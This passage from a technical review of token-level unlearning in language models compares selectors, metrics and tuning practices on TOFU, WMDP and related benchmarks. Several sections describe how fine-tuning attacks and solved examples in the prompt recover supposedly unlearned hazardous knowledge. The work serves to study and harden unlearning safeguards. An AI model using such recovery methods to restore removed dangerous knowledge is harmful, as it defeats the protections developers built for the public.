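Filtering does not transfer to a finished model, because removing a token from the loss prevents the model from learning it but does not remove knowledge the model already has. The researchers came close to testing this when they started filtering partway through pretraining. Filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through. A developer with a finished model still needs a forget loss, which risks over-forgetting and changing predictions elsewhere.

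Filtered models' resistance to retraining doesn't transfer to unlearning either. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU by training the models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered model. At the largest size, recovery took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. RMU's medical loss started about three times as high as that of token removal but fell steeply within a few steps, apparently because RMU had left much of the knowledge easy to recover. Rathi and Radford applied RMU to whole documents, so the test doesn't show whether unlearning only the medical tokens would resist retraining better.

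The advice to filter aggressively is also unsafe for unlearning. If a pretraining filter wrongly marks "was" in a medical sentence, the model misses one of millions of chances to learn the word, but a forget loss applied to the same wrong label makes "was" less likely in similar sentences. A threshold that works for pretraining could therefore damage a trained model, so the developer has to choose a new one by measuring the harm to the retain set.

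## Measuring whether selection helped

A team that proposes a token selector usually claims that the selector finds the target tokens more accurately, that it produces a better unlearned model, or both. These claims need separate tests, because a more accurate selector doesn't always produce a better model.

### Scoring the selector

Researchers usually evaluate a selector by its AUROC, or AUC, which is the share of target–ordinary pairs in which the target has the higher score. Yüce and colleagues report it as a percentage, so guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. The Velling sentence has two targets, "Tallinn" and "1961", and seven ordinary tokens, which makes 14 pairs. WGA weights tokens by their probability, and the targets are the least probable tokens in the sentence, so WGA gets every pair wrong and scores 0. SimImp reverses the order and scores 100.

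A pair with equal scores counts as half. If a hard selection marks a share $h$ of the targets and a share $f$ of the ordinary tokens, this gives

$$\text{AUROC} = 100\cdot\frac{1+h-f}{2}$$

A noun mask that marks "Mara", "Velling" and "Tallinn" includes one of the two targets and two of the seven ordinary tokens, so it scores 61.

Yüce and colleagues computed the AUROC within each answer of the TOFU forget set and averaged the results:

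| Token score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Saturation (WGA) | 33 |
| Difference between two language models or two n-gram models (SU), mask of improbable tokens (SeUL) | 54–63 |
| Importance (low probability), entropy (ETW), noun mask | 67–68 |
| Learned scores (ATWU) | 75 |

Saturation ranks tokens by $p$ and importance ranks them by $1-p$, which reverses the order, so their AUROCs must add up to 100. Both scores show that target tokens tend to be less probable than ordinary ones. Saturation is meant to stop the forgetting in time, so its low score is not a defect.

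SeUL's mask also uses this ranking but divides it into marked and unmarked tokens. All tokens within a group tie, which usually lowers AUROC, so the mask's lower score doesn't prove that it uses worse information than importance does.

ATWU's AUROC of 75 means it orders about three pairs in four correctly. Its AUROC also varied least from answer to answer, with a spread of 9 points against 17 for saturation. But AUROC measures only the order. A selector that gives "Tallinn" 0.51 and "was" 0.50 scores the same as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01, although the first would put almost equal unlearning pressure on both tokens.

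AUROC also counts every piece of a word as a separate target, so ETW scores lower for favouring the first pieces of "Waiter" and "Optometrist" over the later ones, even though the first pieces matter most.

The timing of the measurement also matters, since most scores change as the model forgets. Koh and colleagues compared the weights after three, seven and ten passes over the data. ETW separated informative from structural tokens about equally well at all three points. WGA's weights on informative tokens ended up lower than those the same formula gives on a retrained model, which suggests that WGA had pushed the probabilities of those tokens too low.

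### What the reference labels can show

Zhou and colleagues obtained the labels in this test by asking ChatGPT for the words that answer the question exactly. Yüce and colleagues call these labels ground truth, but the score of 75 only measures agreement with ChatGPT's interpretation of those instructions.

The test can also count a reasonable choice as a mistake. One TOFU question asks for a work by Hsiao Yun-Hwa that her life influenced. The answer names a book and adds that her father's job as a civil engineer influenced it. Strictly, only the title answers the question, but the father's job is also a fact about her that the model should forget. A selector that marks "civil engineer" could lose points.

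Repeated ChatGPT runs differ on about a tenth of the marked words, so even a perfect selector would score below 100 on the labels from any one run. For the same reason, a difference as small as 67 versus 68 is not meaningful.

Importance scored almost the same on a second set of tokens, hand-labelled by Yang and colleagues, as it did here. Entropy beat every other rule on their labels but only tied with importance and the noun mask here. Both sets therefore give evidence that improbable tokens are more often targets, but entropy's advantage over plain probability depends on who labelled the tokens.

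### Eight methods on the same task

The table compares Llama-3.2-1B models that Yüce and colleagues unlearned on the 10% TOFU task, using eight token-weighting methods. The extraction-strength gap is the score on the retain set minus the score on the forget set. Forget quality (FQ), retain degradation (RD) and unlearning quality (UQ) come from the judge model.

| Method | Forget loss | AUROC of its scores | Extraction-strength gap ↑ | FQ ↑ | RD ↓ | UQ ↑ |
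|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATWU | Saturated, score in exponent | 75 | 0.717 | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |
| SatImp | Saturated | 67–68 | 0.704 | 64.7 | 4.1 | 60.7 |
| WGA | Saturated | 33 | 0.696 | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| SU, n-gram auxiliaries | Gradient ascent | 54–63 | 0.559 | 55.4 | 15.8 | 39.7 |
| ETW | Gradient ascent | 67–68 | 0.572 | 48.7 | 9.3 | 39.4 |
| SeUL | Gradient ascent | 54–63 | 0.574 | 42.6 | 6.9 | 35.6 |
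| Noun mask | Distillation | 67–68 | 0.712 | 40.9 | 5.6 | 35.4 |
| SU, language-model auxiliaries | Gradient ascent | 54–63 | 0.514 | 31.3 | 4.1 | 27.2 |

WGA has the worst AUROC but the third-best model. ETW and the noun mask are close to SatImp in AUROC but more than 20 points behind it in UQ. AUROC and model quality don't match here mainly because the methods use different forget losses. All four methods with plain gradient ascent scored between 27 and 40, and even the oracle labels did no better with that loss.

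Among the three methods with a saturated loss, UQ rises with AUROC, from 41.5 to 60.7 to 78.1. Better selection may not explain the last increase, because ATWU also puts its score in the exponent of the loss. Without that change, ATWU's UQ was 58.5, slightly below SatImp's 60.7, even though its AUROC was about 8 points higher. This is the closest comparison available, but it is imperfect because the simpler version of ATWU may not have been tuned separately.

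The tests can also give different results because AUROC is computed over tokens, while the judge counts answers with the right content. A selector can miss most of the tokens in a name and still make the model forget it, or it can find nine targets out of ten and miss the one needed to answer the question.

Koh and colleagues used the same model and task but got nearly the opposite order. In their experiments, ETW and NPO passed TOFU's forget-quality test, while WGA and SatImp failed. The judge scored SatImp highest, at 60.7, followed by NPO at 54.6, WGA at 41.5 and ETW at 39.4. A model does well on TOFU's test by resembling a retrained one, but it can raise the judge's worst-case grade by going further, until no rewording of the question brings out the fact.

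### Metrics that mislead

The noun mask nearly matches ATWU on the extraction-strength gap, 0.712 against 0.717, but the noun mask's UQ is less than half as high. Its forget quality of 40.9 means a worst-case grade of about 55 out of 100, against 93 before unlearning and 14.5 for ATWU. With the noun mask, some rewording still produced the fact for many questions.

Extraction strength does not detect such leaks because it requires an exact match. If the unlearned model answers the Velling question with "Mara Velling was born in Tallinn in the year 1961.", it reveals both facts, but its extraction strength is 0.11, the same as for the model that never saw the text.

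Ranking methods by extraction strength can also put the wrong one first. On the 1% TOFU task with the 1B model, WGA had the largest gap of any method tested, 0.582. The judge gave it 11.1 for forgetting and 16.7 for damage, so its UQ was 0.

This affects the other results too, because Yüce and colleagues tuned every method on TOFU to maximise the extraction-strength gap instead of the more expensive judge scores. The search may therefore have chosen noun-mask settings that changed the wording of the answers more than their content, and other settings might have produced a better judge score.

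Judged forget quality can also mislead when reported alone. JensUn is a whole-sequence method whose forget and retain losses use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. On the 5% task with the 1B model, it had a perfect forget quality of 100 but a retain degradation of 97.3, so it had lost nearly everything it was supposed to keep.

UQ subtracts that damage but not damage to the model's writing, which Yüce and colleagues measure in two ways. The repetition score is based on the frequencies of two- and three-word sequences in answers to ordinary instructions and falls when the model repeats itself. For the win rate, a judge grades the unlearned and original models' answers side by side without knowing which model wrote which. A win rate of 50 means unlearning didn't change the quality of the answers.

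### Against well-tuned methods that select nothing

Improving on plain gradient ascent is weak evidence that selection helped, since almost any change does so. A harder test is to compare selection with the best methods that treat all tokens in the answer alike. The table shows results for the 10% TOFU task.

| Method | Selects tokens | 1B model: UQ ↑ | 8B model: FQ ↑ | RD ↓ | UQ ↑ | Repetition score ↑ | Win rate |
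|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 546 | 50.0 |
| Gradient difference | no | 24.8 | 39.7 | 17.3 | 22.4 | 545 | 48.0 |
| DPO | no | 31.6 | 59.5 | 15.0 | 44.5 | 533 | 38.5 |
| NPO | no | 54.6 | 48.0 | 5.0 | 43.0 | 551 | 48.5 |
| SimNPO | no | 33.9 | 69.3 | 6.5 | 62.8 | 541 | 50.5 |
| RMU | no | – | 87.2 | 1.3 | 85.9 | 540 | 50.5 |
| JensUn | no | 82.8 | 98.0 | 9.6 | 88.3 | 236 | 11.0 |
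| SatImp | yes | 60.7 | 78.6 | 3.0 | 75.6 | 549 | 53.5 |
| ATWU | yes | 78.1 | 95.2 | 3.5 | 91.7 | 558 | 58.0 |

RMU came within 6 points of ATWU on the 8B model without selecting any tokens. It caused less forgetting than ATWU but also less damage. RMU would be the better choice only if a developer weighted a point of damage more than 3.6 times as heavily as a point of forgetting.

JensUn came closer still and beat ATWU on the 1B model, but it made the model's writing much worse. On the 8B model, its repetition score fell by more than half and it won only 11% of the comparisons. MMLU accuracy doesn't reflect this damage, because a model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly without writing a sentence. It was 65.3% for both JensUn and RMU, against 66.6% for the original model.

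Of the eight token-weighting methods compared on the 1B model, NPO scored second highest, behind SatImp. On RWKU, JensUn kept the model fluent and had a UQ of 49.3, about 9 points below ATWU's. JensUn forgot slightly more, so ATWU's lead comes from doing less damage.

### Tuning budgets

RMU's result depends heavily on tuning. Wang and colleagues, who proposed WGA, had found RMU weaker than several preference-based methods on TOFU. Yüce and colleagues searched over RMU's target layer, perturbation strength and learning rate, and report that choosing the wrong layer alone can change UQ a great deal.

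The same problem may exaggerate gains from selection. In Wu and Zhou's TokenUnlearn tests with Llama-2-7B, RMU kept an extraction strength of only 0.30 on the retain set, and hard selection raised this to 0.43. After tuning by Yüce and colleagues, RMU without selection kept 0.989 on Llama-3.1-8B, where the original model scored 0.992. The models differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a baseline with that much room for improvement is easy to beat. Hard selection also changes the update size, which Wu and Zhou call intentional, so RMU needs separate tuning with and without selection.

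Tuning only the weight of the forget loss isn't enough, because the learning rate has a different effect under AdamW with gradient clipping, and a search over loss weights can't correct a bad learning rate. Koh and colleagues used one learning rate for every method and searched over the weight of the forget loss. The best weight for NPO on their 3B model was 1,000 on the 5% task and 0.2 on the 1% task, so using a single weight would have ruined one of the two results. They also tuned the temperature of their own method, ETW, but kept the corresponding settings of NPO and SatImp at values from earlier work.

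Yüce and colleagues gave each method 50 trials on the 1B model, starting from the settings in its original paper, and five more trials to adapt the learning rate to the 8B model. This is one of the more careful procedures in the field, but their list of tuned settings leaves out SeUL, the noun mask and both versions of SU, so readers can't tell whether these four had the same budget. ATWU's settings on TOFU are also all round numbers, such as 0.5, 3 and 7, while the search returned values like 1.28 and 4.39 for other methods, so someone may have chosen ATWU's settings by hand, perhaps after additional runs.

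### Single runs and the judge

On the 10% task, relying on single training runs is a bigger concern than the number of questions. With 400 questions, the worst-case grades of 4.8 for ATWU and 12.8 for RMU differ by about four times the error expected from the choice of questions. But that calculation leaves out differences between training runs, and results from the two versions of the ATWU code differed by more than 11 points on the same task. A difference that large could account for ATWU's lead over RMU, but not its lead over gradient difference.

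The 1% task has only 40 questions, so one question changes the worst-case grade by 2.5 points. The win rates are also imprecise. They all fall on whole or half points, which suggests about 100 test instructions and an error of up to 5 points. ATWU's win rate of 58.0 therefore doesn't prove that unlearning improved its answers.

When the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, disagreed with human graders, it wrongly accepted eight answers and wrongly rejected seven. These errors mostly cancel out in an average, but not in a worst-case grade, which counts a question as leaked if the judge accepts any one answer. If a judge wrongly accepted 2% of incorrect answers and graded ten answers per question, it would wrongly count 18% of the forgotten questions as leaked. The lowest published grades are far below that, so the judge's rate of wrong acceptance must have been lower on those models' answers. Fluent wrong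 answers are probably harder to grade than nonsense, which would favour models that produce nonsense after unlearning.

Both the judge and the model that produced the reference labels come from OpenAI. If both tend to treat the same words as the answer, a selector that matches the labels will also tend to score well with the judge. Human grades on a sample of the final models' outputs would test this.

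### A checking procedure

A developer can test a selector in five steps:

1. Label a few dozen answers by hand under the deletion policy. Compute the selector's AUROC on them for the original model and again halfway through unlearning. A score near 50 means that the selector isn't finding the targets.

2. Run a random-mask control, which marks the same number of tokens in each answer but chooses them at random. For soft weights, shuffle the weights within each answer and leave any saturation in the loss unchanged. If the random version does as well, the gain came from weaker updates. Yüce and colleagues don't report this control.

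3. Tune the selector, the random mask, the same loss without selection and one strong whole-sequence method such as RMU with the same number of trials. Include the learning rate and the strength of the forget loss in each search. Then train each final version with three random seeds, and ignore any gain smaller than the spread between seeds.

4. Ask the forget questions in several new wordings, with and without related questions and answers in the prompt. Keep the worst result for each question and read some of the answers, because a refusal, a wrong fact and a string of repeated letters can all get the same score.

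5. Test fluency on ordinary instructions with a repetition score and a blind comparison against the original model. Test retention on reworded questions about people and subjects close to the forget set, using facts that were not in the retain loss, and then on general knowledge.

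## What goes wrong when the wrong tokens are chosen

If a selector marks ordinary tokens, the model loses language or knowledge it should keep. If it misses tokens that carry the fact, the model can still state the fact in other words. In the Velling sentence, a five-token window around "Tallinn", like the one Wan and colleagues use, also covers "born in". Suppressing that phrase in many biographies makes it less likely after every name. Marking only "Tallinn" does not suppress the answer "the Estonian capital".

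The two errors show up on different tests. Selecting too many tokens lowers scores on the retain set, usually most on questions that resemble the forget set, such as those about other people's birthplaces. Selecting too few can leave those scores intact. The model may no longer give the fact when asked the original question, but it still does when the question is reworded, uses an alias, is in another language or requires a short inference.

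### Selecting too much

Suppose unlearning lowers the probabilities of "born" and "in" after Velling's name to 0.02 each, but that of "Tallinn" only to 0.60. The probability that the model completes "Mara Velling was" with "born in Tallinn" is then 0.00024, which counts as a success on a test that scores the whole answer. But a user who types "Mara Velling was born in" still gets "Tallinn" six times in ten. Fine-tuning the model on other people's biographies will also restore "born in", and the old answer will come back even though the new training data contain nothing about Velling.

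Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, tested how well general damage of this kind predicts recovery. They ran 50 unlearning runs on Llama-3.1-8B to remove the cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. In each run, they recorded when the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, then continued unlearning. Afterwards they fine-tuned every model on facts from the same field that were not in the test questions. This attack usually reversed the forgetting that came after the 0.1% mark, but it never raised accuracy on the test questions above its level at that mark.

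The proposed explanation is that late forgetting breaks general features that the model also uses for harmless text. An attacker's training data contain the same features, so a little training repairs them.

The 0.1% threshold is less certain than the pattern. Sondej and Yang found it by trial and error, as the highest threshold at which the pattern held in these runs. All 50 runs used variants of their own method on one model and one subject, with different losses and learning rates. The threshold is also very strict. When they stopped two standard methods at a 0.1% rise in the loss on Wikipedia text, neither lowered test accuracy by more than one percentage point.

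A later experiment gives a reason to doubt that the threshold always holds. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) unlearned biology facts under a cap on how far the model's predictions on Wikipedia text could drift from the original model's. Loosening the cap a hundredfold lowered the probability of the correct answers after a fine-tuning attack from 7.7% to 0.5%, compared with 16.8% for a model without unlearning. The additional forgetting survived the attack, but MMLU accuracy fell to 49.4%, from 71.3% in the original model. With the five standard methods, the probability of the correct answers after the attack stayed above 11.0% under every cap.

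Solved examples in the prompt can expose shallow forgetting without any fine-tuning. In the same study, NPO lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the biology questions from 0.50 to 0.14. With five solved examples in the prompt, the score rose to 0.51, almost the same as the original model's 0.52 with those examples.

### Damage from the right tokens

Even a perfect token mask doesn't prevent this problem. In one layer of the network, the update that a single token position causes is the outer product of two vectors:

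$$\Delta W = g\otimes a$$

Here $a$ is the activation that enters the layer and $g$ is the gradient that comes back from the output. The overlap between the updates for two facts is then

$$\cos(\Delta W,\Delta W') = \cos(g,g')\cdot\cos(a,a')$$

Two updates overlap strongly only if both their activations and their gradients are similar. Sondej and Yang computed the update that would unlearn "Paris" in "The capital of France is Paris", with no forget loss on the other words. It overlapped by 84% with the update for "Madrid" in "The capital of Spain is Madrid", but by about 10% or less with updates for facts about other subjects. They compared gradients in a one-billion-parameter model without training on them, so the 84% describes the direction of the first step, not the final damage.

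Filtering the update weight by weight removes only part of the damage to other facts. Some earlier methods change a weight only if the forget loss and the retain loss would move it in the same direction. Sondej and Yang tested such filters on the Paris example, using "The capital of Italy is Rome" to decide which weights to leave alone. The remaining damage to "Madrid" was 33% of the wanted effect on a paraphrase, "France's capital is Paris", when they blocked single weights, and 5% when they blocked whole rows and columns of the weight matrix. The difference arises because the update is an outer product. Damage runs along rows and columns, but its exact position within them shifts from fact to fact, so the weights that matter for Rome are not quite those that matter for Madrid. Sondej and colleagues repeat this comparison as part of the motivation for RepSelect. It uses a single example,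 so the percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't show how large the difference is in general.

CIR and RepSelect go further and filter directions, which are combinations of many rows or columns. CIR finds the most common directions in the activations and gradients of the forget set and removes them before computing the update. RepSelect accumulates the gradient over the whole forget set, damps its 512 strongest directions and applies the result in one step. In a related Llama model, the strongest directions corresponded to words like "virus" and "infection", and also to "the", "a" and "in", the ordinary tokens that a mask is meant to leave out of unlearning.

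Within the directions that Sondej and colleagues analysed, the 50 strongest held 34% of a simulated attacker's fine-tuning update, 33% to 41% of the updates from standard unlearning methods, and about 6% of RepSelect's update. The attacker easily undoes the standard methods because it changes the model along the same directions. After the attack, the probability of the correct biology answers was 3.8% with RepSelect and 14.8% with NPO. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect's reduction was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best competitor.

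Their claim that the weaker directions are more specific to the forget set is harder to accept. The ten strongest directions held 19.3% of the variation in the forget text and 4.5% in the retain text, a ratio of 4.3. The weakest group had a ratio of only 1.4, so the strong directions are more specific by this measure. The remaining reasons to avoid them are the attack result and the fact that each strong direction holds more than ten times as much of the retain text's variation as a weak one.

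Neither study compares a token mask with no mask on the same text, so they don't show whether masking makes forgetting harder to reverse. An observation by Sondej and Yang suggests that it might. They wrote their forget set as short sentences with little besides the hazardous fact, and they report that leaving out unnecessary text greatly reduced the disruption, though they give no figure.

### Selecting too little

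Suppressing "Tallinn" can make "the Estonian capital" more likely, since gradient ascent raises the logits of the other tokens at that position. Unlearning a fact in English might also leave it nearly intact in some other languages. Sondej and Yang compared the update for an English sentence about Paris with the updates for its translations and found an overlap of 54% for German, 48% for Spanish, 16% for Russian and 4% for Portuguese.

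Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, call the other training examples that help a model recover a fact its support routes. Their method, GraphSU, looks for these examples before unlearning. GPT-4.1 first breaks each question-answer pair into facts, such as "Velling, born in, Tallinn". A program then links pairs that share a person, a relation or a value, that have similar meanings, or that produce similar gradients. It spreads a score through these links from the examples in the deletion request:

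$$r = \rho\sum_{\ell=0}^{\infty}(1-\rho)^{\ell}\,(P^{\top})^{\ell}s$$

The vector $s$ marks the requested examples, $P$ holds the strengths of the links, $\ell$ counts the steps from a requested example, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the score fades with distance. A sentence like "Born in the Estonian capital, Velling moved to Stockholm" shares Velling's name and the relation, so it scores highly. A page about Estonia that doesn't mention her is farther away, so it scores lower. High-scoring neighbours join the forget set with at most 35% of the weight of the requested examples.

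A token mask still determines what to suppress in each example. In complete deletion, the mask covers the whole answer. Entity deletion targets a person's full profile, including aliases. Partial deletion is the closest to token selection because it targets only the sensitive spans and trains the model to keep the rest of the answer.

Khan and colleagues tested each fact with several kinds of prompts, including paraphrases, fill-in-the-blank questions, aliases and reversed questions. They counted an answer as a leak if its similarity to the target was at least 0.85, as measured by a sentence-embedding model, which turns text into a vector that reflects its meaning. PISTOL is a benchmark of interconnected facts. Each cell gives the share of prompts that produced a leak, first with only the requested examples in the forget set and then with GraphSU.

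| Data and model | Complete | Entity | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, GPT-2 Medium | 93.3% / 46.8% | 96.3% / 54.6% | 100.0% / 81.7% |
| TOFU, Llama-3.2-3B | 93.7% / 13.3% | 25.1% / 15.5% | 94.3% / 87.0% |
| PISTOL, GPT-2 Medium | 56.3% / 6.8% | 26.3% / 4.7% | 41.4% / 29.2% |

The drops for complete deletion are large, but missing routes may not explain all of them. Before any unlearning, GPT-2 Medium leaked on 91.3% of the prompts for complete deletion on TOFU. Unlearning only the requested examples left the rate at 93.3%, so by this measure the run had forgotten almost nothing. Adding neighbours also adds forgetting updates, and no control added the same number of unrelated examples.

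The gain was much smaller on unfamiliar questions. Khan and colleagues had another language model write 736 new prompts without showing it their templates. On these prompts, the same leakage measure gave 93.5% with GraphSU and 96.2% without it. A combination of several other detectors gave 62.1% with GraphSU and 75.7% without it. Each result comes from one training run.

Partial deletion on TOFU leaked on more than 80% of prompts, even with GraphSU. Khan and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to separate a sensitive fact from a safe one in the same answer. But they also used a weaker loss for partial deletion and gave neighbours at most 15% of full weight, so the mask isn't the only possible cause.

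A model can also show both errors at once. After partial deletion on TOFU without the graph, GPT-2 Medium leaked on every prompt and scored only 3.2 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers on the retain set, compared with 55.1 with GraphSU. Unlearning the same tokens more strongly would have been the wrong response to the leaks, because the model had already lost almost everything it should have kept.

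### Facts the model can infer

Even when no remaining sentence contains the fact, a model can sometimes infer it from other facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley in the Harry Potter books. A model that no longer recalls that they are siblings can infer it if it retains the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. The paper's method, DUMIC, searches the model for such chains of facts. It prompts the model for facts about one of the people or things in the target fact, then follows the people and things named in the answers. It also reads out names that appear in the network's inner layers but not in its answers. A language model then checks whether each chain implies the target fact.

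Breaking a chain requires forgetting only one of its facts. DUMIC therefore looks for the set of facts $C$ that breaks every chain at the lowest total cost:

$$C^{*} = \arg\min_{C}\sum_{t\in C}u(t)$$

The cost $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$, on the assumption that a confidently held fact is more valuable to keep.

This assumption can fail for private facts. Suppose the chain to "Tallinn" consists of two facts the model has memorized, "Velling was born in the Estonian capital" with a confidence of 0.99 and "Tallinn is the capital of Estonia" with 0.97. The minimum cut removes the public fact about Estonia's capital and keeps the private fact about Velling. A developer could prevent this by giving public facts infinite weight.

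Wang and colleagues trained two models of about 30 billion parameters to unlearn 100 relations from the Harry Potter books, using NPO as the forget loss together with a retain loss. The path score in the table measures how far unlearning weakened the chains, and "nearby facts" is the share of related questions that the model still answers as before. Higher is better for both.

| What the model unlearns | Qwen3.5-27B: path score | Nearby facts | Gemma4-31B: path score | Nearby facts |
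|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 targets | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Unlearning every supporting fact broke nearly all the chains, but on Gemma it also changed four fifths of the answers about nearby facts. Unlearning the minimum cut raised the path score on Qwen from 0.56 to 0.88, but it also more than doubled the size of the forget set, to 236 examples. When Wang and colleagues used 236 examples of the targets only, the score rose to 0.72, so about half of the improvement came from having more examples and half from choosing supporting facts.

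The path score also counts a chain as broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong, and it doesn't test whether the model can infer the target. On Qwen, unlearning only the targets with gradient ascent scored 0.80, although the training included none of the supporting facts. Much of that score must come from spillover onto related knowledge, which in another test would count as damage.

DUMIC chooses whole facts, so the developer still has to choose which tokens to unlearn in each one. In the sentence about Velling's move to Stockholm, the target is the phrase "the Estonian capital", which a mask for rare words or names would probably miss or only partly cover.

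### Which setting to change

The symptom often indicates whether to change the criterion for a target, the window around it, the budget of selected tokens or the loss.

| Symptom | Probable cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| "Born in" disappears from answers about other people | The mask covers ordinary tokens | Narrow the window or lower the budget |
| "Mara Velling was born in" still leads to "Tallinn" | Forgetting has hit the phrasing more than the fact | Criterion, so that "Tallinn" ranks above "born" |
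| Fluent answers give other people the wrong birthplace | The update for "Tallinn" changes shared directions | Loss: add similar retain examples or filter the update |
| Training on other biographies brings the city back | Forgetting came with general damage | Loss: stop earlier or filter the update |
| "The Estonian capital", an alias or a translation still appears | The criterion covers one form of the fact | Criterion, then the budget to fit the added forms |
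| The original question still returns the city | The push is too weak, or the mask misses the city | Loss if the mask covers "Tallinn", otherwise the criterion or budget |

It makes sense to test the original question first, because if the model still answers it correctly although the mask covers "Tallinn", adding aliases and related sentences won't show whether the selection was too narrow. Raising the budget alone is a poor way to catch "the Estonian capital", because the extra places go to the next-ranked tokens, which may be "born" and "in". The developer should mark the phrase where the text is about Velling's birthplace and leave it unmarked in a text about Estonia.
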